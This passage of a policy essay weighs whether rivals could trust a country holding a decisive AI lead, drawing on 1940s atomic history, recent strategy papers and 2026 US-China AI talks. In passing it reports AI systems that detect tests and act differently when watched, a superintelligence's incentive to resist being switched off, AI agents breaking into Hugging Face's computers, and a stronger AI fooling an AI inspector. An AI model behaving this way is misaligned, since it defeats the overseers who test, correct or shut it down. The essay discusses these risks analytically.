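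Other cases could fill some of these gaps. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it feared that Iraq would build a bomb, so governments do sometimes use force to stop a rival. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the next best comparison may be the attempts to put aviation under international control between 1920 and 1945. Aircraft were more like AI than the bomb was, because private companies built them, many countries had them, and they were useful in peacetime.

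## Could rivals trust a well-meaning holder of decisive AI advantage?

Some writers on AI think rivals would have little to fear from a democracy with decisive advantage. Others think no rival could safely rely on that, and still others think trust is possible only if both sides accept limits before either gets far ahead. Events of the 1940s support parts of each view. The offers that would most reassure a rival would also be the hardest for a leading country to make, and talks between the United States and China have not got as far as any of these offers.

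### The case for trusting a democracy

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes and argues against two prominent figures in AI who said in 2024 that democracies should build the most powerful systems first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over states without it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

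Aschenbrenner put his hope in "the wisdom of the Framers" rather than in American kindness. The Framers wrote the American constitution to divide power so that nobody would hold too much of it. Opponents, courts and reporters would also make it hard for a democracy to plan a conquest in secret. Supporters of this view can point to the late 1940s, when the United States alone had atomic weapons, conquered no one with them and offered to give them up.

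The Berlin blockade was the best test of the argument during those years. Stalin cut off the land routes to the city when Truman had about fifty atomic bombs, and Truman responded by flying in food and coal. An elected leader with the bomb therefore held back under serious provocation, though his restraint did not earn him Stalin's trust. But fifty bombs would not have won a war quickly, so the blockade cannot show how a president would behave if he could win one in an afternoon.

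There is less evidence that a democracy would share its advantage. Amodei's coalition would have to share its AI at least among its own members. The nearest thing to such a coalition in the 1940s was the Anglo-American atomic partnership. Congress ended it in 1946 without knowing what Roosevelt had promised Britain.

According to Katzke and Futerman, Amodei also hoped that military superiority would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without an equal. Americans may remember 1991 as a peaceful victory, but the Chinese Communist Party would probably think first of the ruling party that lost its country. The American policy papers of 1948, which aimed to change how the Soviet Union behaved, had the same drawback.

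Amodei has since sounded less sure that anyone is ready for the power AI would bring. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he called it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social and political systems were mature enough to wield it. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* reports that he still wanted democracies to outpace autocracies, though carefully. He was writing about humanity in general, but a Chinese official could fairly ask why Beijing should trust American institutions more than the head of a leading American AI company does.

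### The case that no rival could afford to

The holder's character might not matter to a rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a superintelligent system would endanger everyone if its holder lost control of it, and would let the holder do as it liked with everyone else if it kept control. Because either outcome would threaten a rival's survival, they write that states "will not sit by quietly". They expect rivals to resort to sabotage, starting with spying and tampering with the AI's training. If that failed, rivals could escalate to cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, or even missile strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear stalemate known as mutual assured destruction.

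Stalin's crash programme supports the first half of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument, since he began it without waiting to see what the Americans would do with the bomb. But he used his spies at Los Alamos to copy the design rather than to sabotage the project, and he had no means of destroying the American factories. We therefore cannot tell from the 1940s what a rival would do if it could cripple the leader's project, as China perhaps could. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell to show that fear of a rising power can lead people to consider attacking it, but Russell was on the side that already had the bomb.

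Katzke and Futerman describe three conditions under which a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war: its rivals might not have noticed what was at stake, it might hide its progress, or its rivals might think they could still win. Stalin was in roughly the third position. He knew about the bomb and expected to have his own within a few years, so he could wait. His patience fits their theory, but they don't find this kind of peace very reassuring, because a race close enough to keep the follower hopeful leaves the leader no time to spare for safety.

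They also think the advantage could change the holder. A system able to defeat foreign armies could also defeat the rest of the holder's country, so the company, project leader or agency in charge of it would find a coup much easier. The constitutional checks that Aschenbrenner relies on might not survive if the project succeeded. The atomic monopoly doesn't help us judge this danger, because atomic bombs are nearly useless for governing a country, and Truman still had to win an election in 1948.

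Even a rival that trusted the present government completely would have to take the possibility of a coup seriously. In the earlier example, a hostile government had a 5 per cent chance each year of replacing a benign one, which left a 36 per cent chance of twenty safe years. If control of superintelligence doubled the yearly chance, the chance of twenty safe years would fall to 12 per cent.

### Accepting limits before anyone is far ahead

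Bohr warned during the war that an offer might look like coercion if it came after one side had gained a long lead. By the same reasoning, a country that wants others to trust its AI should accept binding limits while its lead is still small.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, comes closest to this among recent proposals, though he doubts that any country will suddenly gain a decisive lead. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to advance much faster in some fields than in others. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to be more open about them. He also suggests that the United States use new abilities with restraint, so that others do not conclude it means to subjugate them.

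Mazarr admits there is too little trust for promises alone to work. He relies mainly on making each country hard to disable, for example by dispersing data centres and protecting power grids. He thinks Hendrycks and colleagues drew the wrong lesson from the Cold War. He argues that peace between the nuclear powers came from each side's ability to hit back after an attack, whereas a standing threat to sabotage the other's AI would encourage both to strike first.

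Under his plan, the United States would never let anyone else gain a significant lead, but China could adopt the same rule. Both countries could follow it only if they stayed roughly level, and each would be tempted to get slightly ahead to be safe.

American and Soviet troops withdrew from Czechoslovakia simultaneously in autumn 1945. Stalin agreed to this although only the Americans had the bomb, which supports the idea of mutual restraint, but neither country's survival depended on keeping troops there. Nobody tested early restraint on atomic weapons themselves, because Roosevelt rejected Bohr's approach and Truman did not pursue Stimson's. The Baruch Plan came late, so its failure doesn't show whether an earlier offer would have worked.

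The right moment to make such an offer may also pass quickly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The United States took ten months after Hiroshima to present a plan for controlling the bomb. At the recent pace, the lead among AI models would change about six times in that period. Governments would probably have to work out the terms before they knew which of them would need reassuring.

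### What could a holder offer?

A country with a large lead in AI could try to reassure its rivals in several ways, which differ mainly in how much power they transfer.

| Offer | What a rival could check | What the holder would give up, and when | What would happen if either side quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the benefits | What arrives | Money and products, for as long as it chose | Deliveries would stop and the holder would keep its lead |
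| Joint development | The joint project, from inside | Its know-how, from the start | Both would keep what they had learned |
| Outside inspection | Declared sites, and perhaps what ran on them | Some secrecy, from the start | The other would have a warning, perhaps a short one |
| A cap on capability | Large data centres, but not small ones | Its chance of a decisive lead, before it had one | The race would restart |
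| Commitments built into the AI | Very little at present | The freedom to give certain orders, after training | The holder could retrain the system or use another |

### Sharing the benefits, or the work

Sharing benefits is the easiest of these offers for the holder to make, and it reassures a rival least. If the holder gave other countries new medicines and access to its best model over the internet, they would be richer but no safer. Once their hospitals and factories depended on the model, they would have a new reason to worry about the next president, who could threaten to switch it off.

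Chips already delivered, or a copy of the model, would be more reassuring because the holder could not take them back. But they would also strengthen the rival, so the holder would hesitate to provide them. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Joint development would transfer more. Hendrycks and colleagues compare proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries share, to the Baruch Plan. They say policymakers have shown less interest in the idea than in an American project to build superintelligence.

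The British experience of the Manhattan Project is the best evidence from the 1940s in favour of joint projects. After Congress cancelled the American promises, British scientists still used what they had learned at Los Alamos to build a bomb. Partners in an AI project would have similar protection against broken promises, and perhaps better. Each could keep an up-to-date copy of the model, whereas a government that seized an atomic plant in 1946 would have had something the others lacked. The country with the most chips would still get more use out of the model.

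Under joint development, though, the leader would lose much of its lead as soon as the foreign scientists had settled in. Either country could also use what it learned to run a secret project at home, so the two would still need a way to check on each other.

### Inspection

Satellite images can show a huge data centre but not whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a superintelligence. Inspectors inside the building might find out, but they would also see secrets unrelated to the agreement. In 1946 Soviet leaders could expect foreign inspectors to find bombing targets, and AI inspectors could similarly learn how to disrupt a data centre's power and cooling.

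Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to the agreement. A human inspector might reveal more. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible, and compare the openness they want to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory to look for military preparations.

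A country with much better AI might be able to fool an AI system used for inspection, or supply one that overlooked certain things, and the weaker country might never know. Dmitri Skobeltsyn had a similar worry in 1946, when he expected any international atomic authority to be American in practice. Inspection by AI would therefore work best between near equals, who could each examine the system's code, and worst for a rival facing a holder of decisive advantage.

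If the holder expelled the inspectors, its rivals would at least know that something was wrong. The Acheson-Lilienthal report assumed about a year's warning, but a government whose chips were already running might need only months or weeks.

### Agreeing not to build it

Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree not to develop superintelligence. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

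Suppose one country thinks there is a probability p that the other will hold back. It can expect a score of 10p from holding back, and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. It should hold back if

10p > 1 + p

which is true whenever p is greater than one in nine. Inspection could then be quite poor and still be good enough. Katzke and Futerman draw much the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They argue that the more dangerous a race would be, the less certain each side needs to be of the other.

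This result depends on giving being left behind a score of zero, only slightly worse than racing. Katzke and Futerman assume that the first country to build superintelligence would have all the others at its mercy, but they can defend the score because they expect a race to end in war, loss of control or dictatorship anyway. A government less worried about those dangers would choose different numbers. If it scored being left behind at −50, it would need to be about 86 per cent sure of the other country's restraint before holding back. If it valued winning alone at more than 10, it would race even if it was certain that the other would not.

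Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary halt would not work because armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be easier to detect than most military uses of AI because it would need the largest data centres. They also propose outside auditors, protection for whistleblowers and controls built into the chips. Inspectors in 1946 would have had a harder task because peaceful and military atomic work looked so alike.

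Katzke and Futerman concede that the difference might not last. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed every year, a hypothetical rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 3,000 in five years. Inspectors would then have to watch many more buildings.

A cap has one large advantage over the Baruch Plan. If the two countries agreed on it before either had built a superintelligence, both could stop on the same day, and neither would have to disarm while the other kept its weapons. The leader would still lose the advantage it had hoped for. If either side later quit, the country with more chips would restart faster, so the follower would probably want a limit on chips too.

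### Promises built into the AI

The next president could still go back on any of these offers. Rendall and colleagues mention in a single sentence that AI might let countries make binding commitments, as Truman could not. For example, the United States might train its system to refuse any order to disable another country's nuclear weapons, then invite Chinese experts to examine it. Katzke and Futerman want something similar to protect Americans from their own government. They think a superintelligent system should put constitutional or moral principles above its operators' orders, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal command.

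At present the visiting experts would struggle to interpret what they saw. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards an AI's behaviour, but the reasons for that behaviour remain largely unknown. Leading systems can also often detect tests, and sometimes act differently as a result. A system that refused every forbidden order during the visit might therefore obey one the following week.

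Even a reliable test would cover only the system that the holder chose to show. The holder could keep an unrestricted copy of its AI or later retrain the restricted one, so a rival would also need to inspect everything else the holder was running.

A commitment that nobody could undo would be more convincing but also more dangerous. If no future president could remove the restriction, engineers could not correct a mistake in it. The same technique could make a threat impossible to withdraw, and Rendall and colleagues expect binding commitments to help coercion as well as cooperation.

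Hendrycks and colleagues briefly suggest joint off-switches that would let rivals shut down a dangerous project together. An off-switch would give the weaker country some real power, whereas Britain's veto over the atomic bomb was a clause in a secret agreement, and Britain gave it up in 1948. But a rival might use the switch in an unrelated quarrel. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a superintelligent system would have a strong incentive to stop anyone from turning it off.

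### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but they have not announced any inspections or any cap on AI capabilities. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts. The American text calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in particular.

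InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, says the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but the White House did not say when it would open, which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. He thought a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as agents built with OpenAI's models had recently done at the AI company Hugging Face. Such a channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not protect a country from a rival that deliberately used its AI lead against it.

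In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik). This may be the most useful part of the talks. The countries could not agree on a cap without first agreeing on how to measure what a model can do, and their experts can discuss that without either government giving much away. Such a discussion is close to the modest first conversation that Bohr wanted in 1944. But technical agreement may not lead any further. In October 1946 the United Nations' scientists found no technical reason why atomic control was impossible, and the negotiations failed anyway.

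Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set up basic safeguards for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither country could easily check that the other was keeping this pledge, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a machine chose its target. The pledge would also allow a president to use AI against a rival as long as he gave the order himself.

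At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may be sincere, but the country that is behind has more to gain from limits, as the Soviet Union did when Gromyko proposed banning the bomb.

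Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. American officials can reasonably want both to protect their lead and to talk about its dangers. In July 1946, their predecessors tested two bombs at Bikini while negotiating over the Baruch Plan, and they probably saw no contradiction either.

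VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief probably makes an attack less likely, for the reason Katzke and Futerman give, but also makes a cap harder to negotiate, because both governments may still hope to win.

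In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Even if he meant it, his term ends in January 2029 and he cannot make that promise for his successor.
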